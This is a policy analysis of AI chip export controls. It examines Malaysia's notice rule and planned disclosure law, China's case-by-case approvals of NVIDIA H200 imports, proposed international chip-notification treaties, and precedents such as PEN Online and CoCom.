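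Beijing has also protected Huawei's market on its own. It told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 and to pause their orders for the H200, and it reportedly made some later approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips. This weakens the claim that American restrictions create the protected market, but it also means a new restriction could achieve less. NVIDIA said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Its $2.4 billion of sales there in the three months to October were of less advanced chips. The committees would be notified of those sales only if the chips reached one of the bill's limits, such as the one on memory bandwidth.

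## Notice to, and refusal by, the importing country

An importing country can block a chip sale that the exporting country has approved. It runs customs and can inspect the data centres, so it can find out where chips go after delivery more easily than the US government can. In December 2026, Malaysia, where the data centre industry was growing fast, still had no list of the companies importing AI chips. China knew how many chips its largest companies wanted and blocked most of those chips from entering the country.

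### Malaysia's 30-day notice

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced a notification rule for advanced AI chips leaving the country. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), anyone who exports the chips, reloads them in Malaysia for another destination or carries them through the country must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead. The ministry said the rule would help "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding US-origin AI chips to Malaysia's main list of controlled goods, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

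The directive uses the same performance limits as the US controls of 2023 and sets no minimum quantity, so it covers even a single H200. Exporters email a form giving the model, the quantity, the end user, the end use and the route. The ministry then tells them whether they need a permit, and a permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. A shipment that lacks a required US licence should therefore fail to get a Malaysian permit too.

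Neither the directive nor the ministry's guidance sets a deadline for officials to answer or explains what happens if they don't. Malaysia reported the measure to the World Trade Organization as "non-automatic licensing", according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). That category suggests that a shipment could not go ahead just because officials had not answered.

It is less clear who has to file. The directive requires notice only if the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction, or a deal with somebody involved in them. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), concludes that on a plain reading an exporter with no such suspicion need not notify anyone. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*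 leaves open how far the ministry will scrutinise ordinary commercial sales to Chinese technology companies, which worry Washington most. But in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, MITI tells exporters to send the form for every chip that meets the specification, whatever they suspect. A trader who shipped H200s to a Chinese internet company without notice could argue in court that the directive, not the guideline, is the law.

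A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, about $4.8 million. That is little more than five eight-chip H200 servers cost on the mainland Chinese market in October 2026, based on prices in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The prison term for individuals, which can reach ten years, is probably the stronger deterrent.

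### Why a record of exits misses the entries

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its regulations don't make data centres name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. To know how many chips are in the country, officials would need two figures:

chips in the country = chips that entered − chips that left

The notice rule gives a partial count of the chips leaving the country, because it covers only the exits that exporters declare. Suppose a company brings 5,000 H200s into Malaysia and later sends 1,000 of them to China without telling anyone. An inspector who finds 4,000 chips at the data centre has no reason to think any are missing. If the ministry had recorded the arrival, the inspector could ask where the other 1,000 went.

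Ordinary customs paperwork has evidently not been enough for Malaysia to keep track of imported chips. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. On 1 December the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the US government for a list of the importers so that officials could create records and watch for equipment leaving later.

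The United States can help most with future shipments, because its November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a licence for sales to Malaysia or report them. For older shipments, NVIDIA's records may show only the sale to a distributor or server maker.

The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that Malaysia had not approved the shipments then under suspicion, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The chips may still have left, since a smuggler would not have asked for approval.

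### The disclosure law

On 12 November 2026 Johari announced that Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) they import. The government also wants to know where each site is and which operators and large cloud companies are involved in it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency Bernama, adds that 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects were running.

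Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. The Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against such re-exports. The timing of this review, 16 months after the notice rule took effect, suggests that the government shares the lawyers' doubts about which exports the rule covers.

The new law would supply the missing count of arrivals, but the Digital Ministry does not expect to present its data-centre bill to Parliament until 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Johari also said that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. The records would therefore help to enforce American rules but would not measure the total computing power in Malaysia, and their coverage would change whenever the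 US changed its thresholds. The 2025 directive covers chips of any origin, so a powerful chip outside US controls might need a notice to leave Malaysia even though nobody had to declare its arrival.

Electricity figures can expose a large discrepancy, such as a site that is declared to have 5,000 H200s but never draws close to the 6.4 megawatts they need. They are much weaker evidence of a partial diversion. A thousand H200s draw about 1.3 megawatts, so removing them from a 100-megawatt site would lower its consumption by little more than 1 percent, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of chips from power consumption alone, and noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers or admit inspectors.

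#### Landlords and tenants

Many operators cannot name the final users. Under colocation, the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers. The operator can read the electricity meter and control who enters the building, but it has no need to log in to the machines. The tenant may rent the servers to a second company, which may run AI services for thousands of clients.

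*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes a New York Times report of such a chain in Malaysia. According to that report, a company called Speedmatrix operated NVIDIA chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the conglomerate YTL. YTL's lease would identify Speedmatrix as the tenant but need not mention Alibaba, and Alibaba's own customers would appear only in Alibaba's records.

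Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says most operators are also bound by confidentiality agreements. He suggests a secure reporting channel so that the authorities can identify affected sites without exposing commercial information. A statute could override such agreements, but landlords cannot report names they never had. The tenant that owns the chips and whoever rents them out would have to report those names. Johari said the ministry had no details yet from operators about their Chinese customers, but would collect customer information under the new requirements. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

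### How China approves purchases

The Chinese government has said little in public about its control of chip purchases. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, openly summoned NVIDIA over the H20 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A year later an embassy spokesperson, asked about the H200, said only that China favoured cooperation and opposed the "politicisation" of trade. The two ministries that reportedly handle the purchases did not answer questions from Reuters in November 2026. Nearly everything known about the procedure and the quantities therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

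Chinese authorities cited security when they told companies in 2025 not to buy the H20. They took a more elaborate approach to the H200. Officials held emergency meetings after President Trump's announcement that December, and by 22 December they had not approved a single purchase, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Press reports since then describe a procedure with four parts:

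1. The company states how many chips it wants and what for. The National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's planning agency, and the industry ministry put these questions to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.
2. It explains why a Chinese chip would not do, a condition that Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports from July 2026.
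3. The planning agency decides on each purchase separately, according to Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.
4. Customs enforces the decision. In January 2026 customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter China at all.

The reports mention no minimum order, no review period and no written grounds for refusal. In practice, a lack of response amounts to a refusal, because the chips stay at the border until somebody approves them. This is an import licence by the definitions used for American rules, except that companies can't look up the conditions.

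The reported quantities shrink at nearly every stage:

| Date | What journalists' sources reported | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Orders by Chinese companies | More than 2 million |
| January 2026 | Conditional approval for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together | More than 400,000 |
| July 2026 | Possible ceiling on all approvals | Under 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Received by ByteDance and by Tencent | About 10,000 each |
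| November 2026 | Stored in Hong Kong, awaiting entry | About 600,000 |

China's January approvals of H200 purchases came with conditions that officials and companies were still negotiating, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα ενέκρινε τις αγορές των τσιπ H200 της Nvidia*, a Greek version of a Reuters report. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May, Chinese companies with US permission to buy had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that month that the H200 had earned nothing in China and that the company did not know whether any imports would be allowed, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

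Beijing relented slightly in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had together received 20,000, about 5 percent of the number conditionally approved in January. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, but Beijing had still not approved large-volume imports.

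NVIDIA gave no reason when it halted these sales in November, so Beijing's refusal may not have been the cause. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the previous quarter's $2.4 billion in sales covered all licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, and that NVIDIA did not disclose the H200's share.

#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, and regulators told companies they could ship H200s there and use them in the city. A company in Beijing could then use the chips remotely. The Chinese government's control therefore restricts where the chips are located more strictly than which Chinese companies may use them.

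Goel notes, however, that Hong Kong is short of power and data-centre space. Running 600,000 H200s in eight-chip servers would take about 765 megawatts before cooling, more than half of Malaysia's entire data-centre capacity. Most of the stockpile was therefore probably not in use.

Prices suggest that the refusals caused a shortage on the mainland. By late October, sellers there were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Growing demand for AI must account for some of that rise. CNA reports that small quantities still reached the mainland through intermediaries despite the refusals.

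#### Security, industry or bargaining

Press reports and analysts give three reasons for the restrictions. Officials reportedly fear that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, in part because the chips must pass through the United States before reaching China. They also want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and at one point considered requiring a fixed ratio of domestic chips with each H200 purchase. Others see the restrictions as a negotiating tactic. Khawam quotes Chris McGuire, the former US official, who thought China was "almost certainly" holding out for something, given how badly its companies needed computing power.

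Beijing's desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains the pattern best. A government that mainly feared sabotage would be unlikely to give the chips to its leading AI companies for their most valuable work, or to let them run the chips in Hong Kong. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese processors for running finished models, where they can compete. Bargaining may have been a factor early on, but Beijing was still withholding large-scale approval almost a year after Trump's offer.

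### Lacking information and refusing with it

China's officials know what companies want because a few large buyers have to ask before chips can enter, and those buyers also depend on the government's goodwill in many other matters. Traders notify Malaysia only when chips are about to leave, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to file. The Malaysian ministry could close much of this gap, without first identifying every final user, by having importers file its existing form before chips arrive. The form already covers the model, quantity and end user.

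Malaysia might not refuse shipments even if it had better information. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Amir Hamzah promised to comply with American rules, and the government pledged to tell operators not to house or serve companies on the US blacklist. But Johari urged operators to go ahead with their projects. Malaysia earns money from data centres whoever uses them, while the harm Washington fears from Chinese access falls mainly on the United States. Malaysia's strongest reason to refuse a shipment is the risk of losing access to American chips.

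China had the information and its own reason to refuse, and it kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had been willing to sell. But it refused to let them in so that it could build up its domestic chip industry, and it made exceptions for training advanced models, the use that American supporters of chip controls most want to prevent.

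## Proposed agreements under which states would notify each other

An international agreement could make requests like Malaysia's for a list of chip importers unnecessary. Each government would tell the others, or a shared body, which chips it has and where new ones are going. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023. The most detailed requires 14 days' notice before chips move, but it also requires approval, so its notices work more like licence applications.

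That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it as a treaty text with 15 articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 5,000 H200s could reach in two to three days with 8-bit arithmetic. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To enforce these limits, members would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

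### Clusters of more than 16 chips

Members would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more processing power or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on jobs together. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so members would have to declare a cluster of three.

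The processing limit is 253,184 TPP, about 2% of the 12 million threshold in the US rule of November 2026. The memory limit covers chips that are more capable than their TPP indicates. It would take 107 of NVIDIA's H20s to exceed the processing limit, but only 14 to exceed the memory limit.

The proposal sets the threshold at 16 H100 chips partly because of how long illegal training would take on undeclared chips. By the proposal's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one.

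As chips improve, it would take fewer of them to exceed this limit, and five GB300s already do. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Each member would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find all covered clusters in its territory, list them and bring them together in declared facilities. Owners would still own their chips. Operators of large data centres could leave the hardware in place and admit monitors, while owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a shared building and use them remotely. Splitting up a cluster to avoid the limit would be a breach.

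The deadline is ambitious. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on owners' reports and check them against the sales records of chip and server makers. Some countries might also need to build more data-centre space before they could move the chips. Scher and colleagues consider a staged deadline, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000, but warn that it could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

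By the same 120-day deadline, each member would file a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write off chips and then secretly sell them.

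### Fourteen days' notice of a transfer

A government would have to notify the technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. Each member would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report sooner. The technical body would have to approve the transfer before it went ahead, and inspectors could watch it. For a shipment between countries, both governments would also coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the body. Governments could report a transfer afterwards only in a safety or security emergency.

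Read literally, the notice rule covers even a single chip. The accompanying commentary suggests a narrower reading, since it expects members only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips and rejects a requirement to register every sale. Negotiators would have to settle which reading applies.

Suppose a server maker in Mexico wants to ship 5,000 H200s to a data centre in Germany, and both countries are members. The technical body would presume approval, as it would for all chip sales between members. But the presumption only guides the officials who decide, and the text gives them no deadline, so if they had not answered by day 14, the servers could not yet ship. If the buyer were in a non-member country, the presumption would be denial.

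The notice rule would therefore do little to reduce purchases between members. Other parts of the draft would do more, since a governing Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, and the ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to order 5,000 chips at once.

### Who could stop a purchase

Most members could not block another member's purchase and might not learn of it in time. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but does not guarantee other members the same information.

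The United States and China would be the Council's first members, and each member could veto any decision of the technical body. Either country could therefore stop the German order by vetoing its approval. Vetoing a refusal would be less useful, because the order would still lack the approval it needs. A member would not have to give a reason for its veto, and the draft sets no time limit for using it.

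Any other member that distrusted the German buyer could use the dispute procedure by sending its concern to Germany, the Council and the head of the technical body. Germany would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain, leaving about nine of the 14 days to consider the reply. Raising a concern would not by itself halt the shipment, but the technical body could withhold approval until it was satisfied.

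### Suspected breaches

If the explanation did not settle the matter, the complaining member could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a breach, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

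The Council decides by consensus, however, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft compensates by protecting whistleblowers and by letting members watch each other with their own satellites and intelligence services.

The draft agreement also lets a member take "protective actions" alone if there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Any unauthorised training run above the agreement's limits is presumed to be an attempt to develop superintelligence. Protective actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Force is meant as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

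That leaves few steps between a vetoed inspection and a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues respond that states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that written conditions make the threat clearer and harder to misuse.

### Selling only to certified countries

Governments could instead decide which countries may buy advanced chips at all. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had failed to show it met the standards of a new International AI Agency. The agreement would develop in four phases:

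1. Chip makers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry, and each chip gets a unique identity. Reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with.
2. A chain of custody records who is responsible for each chip. If a chip is diverted, its last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors make random checks.
3. Makers build security features into new chips, such as location checks or a component that stops the chip working without regular permission.
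4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The registry and the chain of custody would mainly record purchases. A general limit on who can buy would come only in the last phase. Belfield gives neither a figure for what counts as a large quantity nor a notice period. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, had already proposed certifying whole jurisdictions and restricting trade with uncertified ones.

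Certification spares ordinary buyers a wait, because officials judge a country once rather than every order. But if Malaysia were certified, a data centre there could receive 5,000 H200s without further review, and a tenant might smuggle 1,000 of them to another country. The other members could withdraw Malaysia's certificate, but that would punish every data centre in the country for one tenant's conduct. A chain of custody would help by showing which company last held the missing chips.

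Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, and concedes that Beijing might see the agreement as hostile. In 2024 he argued that US export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because Washington has since offered China H200s without requiring it to join any such agency, and Beijing has turned most of them away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites the proposal in a discussion of the settings in which governments might use controls built into chips.

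### Registries without a veto

A registry would require less of governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a global supply registry to which chip makers and factories would report their output, chip specifications and sales. An international body would keep the registry, and inspectors would compare its entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. If a maker reported selling 5,000 chips to a data centre that recorded only 4,000, inspectors could ask about the other 1,000.

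Governments could use the registry to investigate exporters with suspicious figures or refuse them licences, and could punish false reports with fines or a loss of export rights. The registry itself would not control exports, but the paper also proposes measures that would limit purchases directly, including production quotas and a ceiling on how many chips each buyer may import. National agencies would still issue the licences, under rules that the participating countries had agreed.

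Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a registry of owners. Anyone who owned AI chips or ran a data centre would tell a central regulator how many chips they had and where, and each sale would require an update with the new owner and location. They think governments could set this up in less than a year without new technology, given as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

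An update sent when the chips change hands comes too late for anyone to object. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate measure that would allow objections, in which members would keep a shared list of countries and limit what is exported to them. In effect, a seller would need a licence from an international authority to supply a country on the list. They doubt that such an arrangement would last if a member decided to break it.

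| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; no clear minimum for transfers | "Large quantities" | A performance benchmark, not yet set | No number of chips set |
| Who receives the information | Technical body, which passes it to the US and China | Registry of the participating states | International body | Central regulator |
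| Notice before a sale | 14 days before transfer | None set | None set | None set; update at sale |
| Who can object | Technical body, US, China | Exporting states, if the buyer's country is not compliant | National licensing agencies | International authority, if members adopt the shared export list |
| If nobody responds | No transfer | Sale to a compliant country goes ahead | Registry does not stop the sale | Registry does not stop the sale |
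| Sanction | Loss of hardware, trade sanctions, force | Loss of access to chips | Fines, loss of export rights | Outside the paper's scope |

### Military and commercial secrets

A list of every large cluster, with its location and serial numbers, would be valuable to a spy or a military planner. States have particular reason to worry under the MIRI draft, which would gather chips in declared sites partly to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Companies would also have concerns, because a competitor could infer from an order for 50,000 chips how fast a firm plans to grow, and the technical body would forward the details to Washington and Beijing unredacted.

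Governments have disclosed comparable secrets before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. Companies have been less willing to share theirs. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. He proposes limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters and having inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks.

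How much a notice reveals depends on the size of the site. If intelligence services can already find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a notice about a larger one mostly confirms what rival governments know. They might learn something new from a notice about an order for 5,000 chips. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, but those sites would still have to be on the register.

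A purchase notice needs to include only the number and type of chips, the sender, the recipient and the route. It can omit any information about the models that the buyer will train, so secrecy is a much stronger objection to inspecting how a company uses its chips than to reporting their purchase. Armed forces are the exception, since they may want to hide a site's existence.

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to their treaty that would begin with less sensitive information. At first, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the location and capacity of the data centres for their most consequential AI systems once a year, and give advance notice of very large training runs. Neither could object, so these early stages would create a record and build some trust but would not limit either country's computing capacity or training runs.

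### Countries that stay outside

An agreement does not bind sellers and buyers in countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

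Their main answer is that outsiders would find few sellers. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Outsiders would keep their existing chips, but Belfield points out that stockpiles quickly become outdated, so a country without new supplies could not compete for long and would have a reason to join.

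This answer depends on which states join. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a delicate case because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it admits international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether China joins matters even more in the long run. Its chip factories would be monitored if it did, but if it stayed outside, as Belfield expects, it could supply itself with chips and perhaps, in time, supply other countries that had not joined.

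The MIRI draft would also let a company from a non-member country rent chips in a member's data centre, under the same monitoring as other users, although it mentions a ban on such rentals as an option.

A country might also join, buy as many chips as it could under the presumption of approval, and then leave. The draft would require a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the country would have to hand over or destroy its clusters. A government that wanted to keep its chips might refuse. The authors acknowledge this, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

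### Objections meant to slow a rival

A country that can stop a rival's purchases may do so whether or not it suspects a breach. The MIRI draft is vulnerable to this because it gives both the United States and China a veto. American cloud companies rely on processors made in Taiwan, and each shipment would need the technical body's approval, which China could veto. The United States could likewise block a delivery from a Chinese factory to a data centre in Beijing, because the notice rule also covers domestic transfers.

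Each government would have some reason to avoid using its veto. The presumption of approval would make a veto look like an exception that needed explaining, though the presumption guides only the technical body and the text does not restrict the veto. The other side could also retaliate with a veto of its own, but that threat would not deter both governments equally. A freeze on all deliveries would probably harm the United States more, since it is adding advanced chips faster than China, and a Chinese government that felt it was falling behind might welcome one. A member could complain that a veto was an abuse, but the complaint would go to the Council, where the country that cast the veto could block any decision.

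Certification would prevent disputes over individual orders, but members could still delay certifying a competitor. Belfield accepts that his agreement would divide countries into those that may have the chips and those that may not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. A country could regain access by meeting the standards. This is a fair answer to the objection if the agency judges compliance independently, but less so if the exporting countries control the agency and also compete with the applicant.

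Negotiators could make obstruction harder by letting transfers between members go ahead after 14 days unless a Council member objected in that time and produced evidence of a breach. An independent panel would then examine the evidence. This would replace the licence in the MIRI draft with a notification rule that includes a right to object. However, a shipment would also go ahead if its hidden buyer was discovered only after the 14 days.

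## Schemes in which one state could object to another's purchase

The draft rules for AI chips are untested, but since 1950 governments have had several ways to object to one another's sales of other sensitive goods. The table compares four international schemes.

| | Drug-making chemicals | Iran procurement channel | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Planned exports | Planned sales of nuclear-related goods to Iran | Planned sales of embargoed goods to Communist countries | Refusals and some completed approvals |
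| Who receives it | Importing country | UN Security Council and a working group | All members | All members |
| Time to respond | No common deadline | 20 working days, then 5 | 18 days, with extensions | None |
| Who can stop a sale | Importing country, with the exporter's help | Normally any country in the nuclear deal | Any member | Only the exporting country |
| If nobody responds | Export can go ahead | Sale is approved | Sale waits | Sale is unaffected |

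### Notices for drug-making chemicals

Many chemicals used to make illegal drugs also have ordinary industrial uses, so governments cannot just ban them. Article 12 of the 1988 UN drug convention lets an importing country ask for advance notice of shipments, which exporting countries must then provide. Since 2006 they have done so through PEN Online, a pre-export notification system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked for notices, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025).

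An importing government that doubts a shipment can object, and the exporting government can then suspend or stop it. INCB asks importing governments to reply "in a timely manner, where necessary", without giving a number of days. A shipment can therefore leave even if nobody in the importing country has opened the notice. *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), an INCB slide deck for an industry conference, reports that governments had viewed 85 percent of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, which leaves about 75,000 unviewed.

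In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices, or 660 a week. Importing governments objected to 8 percent of them, about 2,750, compared with 5 percent the year before. Most objections were administrative, and exporters could later send most of the shipments once investigators found no evidence of a crime. The share of shipments that never reached the buyer was therefore lower than 8 percent, but nobody has a reliable count. Only nine governments reported stopped shipments in their returns for 2023, and INCB knew of other shipments that governments had stopped on evidence of diversion but had not reported.

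Stopping one dangerous shipment can justify many routine notices. In March 2025, authorities used PEN Online to stop three tonnes of a chemical used to make fentanyl. The shipment could have produced between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, according to *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026). The chemical had come under international control only three months earlier. Exporters sent more than 34,000 notices that year.

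Notice does not ensure that goods reach the declared country. France used the system to announce a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both ingredients of methamphetamine. INCB believes that traffickers diverted the shipment inside the European Union.

Traffickers also switch to chemicals that need no notice. In the year to November 2024, governments used a separate INCB platform to report more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances, of which only 18 were under international control. Some of the others were "designer precursors", which chemists create to get around the list, much as NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall below US performance limits. INCB has added a voluntary system for unlisted chemicals, and importing governments have objected to about 13 percent of the notices sent through it. China has a stricter rule for certain chemicals going to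 specified countries. The exporter needs a letter of non-objection before shipping, so the sale cannot go ahead without a reply.

INCB can also judge whether a quantity is plausible. It asks governments to estimate how much of certain chemicals their countries legitimately need each year, and 185 have supplied at least one estimate. However, more than 45 countries and territories have some estimates that are over ten years old. If planned shipments approach or exceed the estimate, INCB can ask the importing government to explain. An official who receives notice of 5,000 H200s has no comparable figure for the country's needs.

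Poor reporting remains common even though the treaty has 191 member states. According to unofficial notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), the US delegation to the UN drug commission complained in March 2026 that too few countries had asked for notices and that 27 had submitted no information on these chemicals for more than ten years.

### The procurement channel for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to buy nuclear-related goods for permitted uses, but only through a supervised procurement channel. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, the exporting state had to submit each proposed sale in advance. A working group of the countries in the deal, including Iran, had 20 working days to review it. Normally, one participant's disapproval was enough to block the sale. If no participant disapproved, the group recommended approval, and the recommendation took effect unless the Security Council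 rejected it within five working days.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and stopped taking part in the reviews, but the other participants kept the channel open. By late May 2025 the working group had held 99 meetings, including five in the preceding six months, when it had no proposals to review, according to the report forwarded in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (Sekeris, 2025).

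The absence of refusals in that period does not show that the channel approved sales readily, because there was nothing to refuse. The lack of sales does not show that the veto was restraining them either, because the United States had brought back its own sanctions and made the channel unattractive to sellers. A company that sold to Iran risked losing American customers and banks even if the working group approved the sale.

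The channel closed in September 2025, when UN sanctions on Iran returned. Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of breaching the deal and started the procedure for restoring the sanctions. Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. The channel depended on a wider political bargain, so it ended when the bargain did, even though its own procedures were still running.

### CoCom and the sale of computers

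The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950. Its members, the United States and its main allies, agreed on goods that none of them would sell to Communist countries without the others' consent. CoCom had no treaty and worked in secret. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), contains a rare count of its decisions.

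A company that wanted to sell something on the embargo list asked its government to request an exception. The committee's members met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and all of them had to agree. The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days. If it didn't, it automatically postponed the case for two weeks, after which the requesting government could allow further extensions of a week each. A country that did not answer therefore delayed the sale.

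Members had disagreed about this rule. In one debate on the exceptions procedure, recorded in CoCom minutes, Britain proposed that the exporting country should decide after taking full account of the others' views, while the United States wanted unanimous agreement. In the 1970s, the committee's practice was to require unanimity.

Its recorded results, from OTA, were as follows:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Share refused |
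|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% |

Any member of the committee could veto a request. In 1977 the committee refused 31 requests, 30 of which the United States had objected to. American exporters accounted for 419 of that year's requests, and by OTA's count of cases the committee refused none of them, so the refusals affected only exporters in allied countries.

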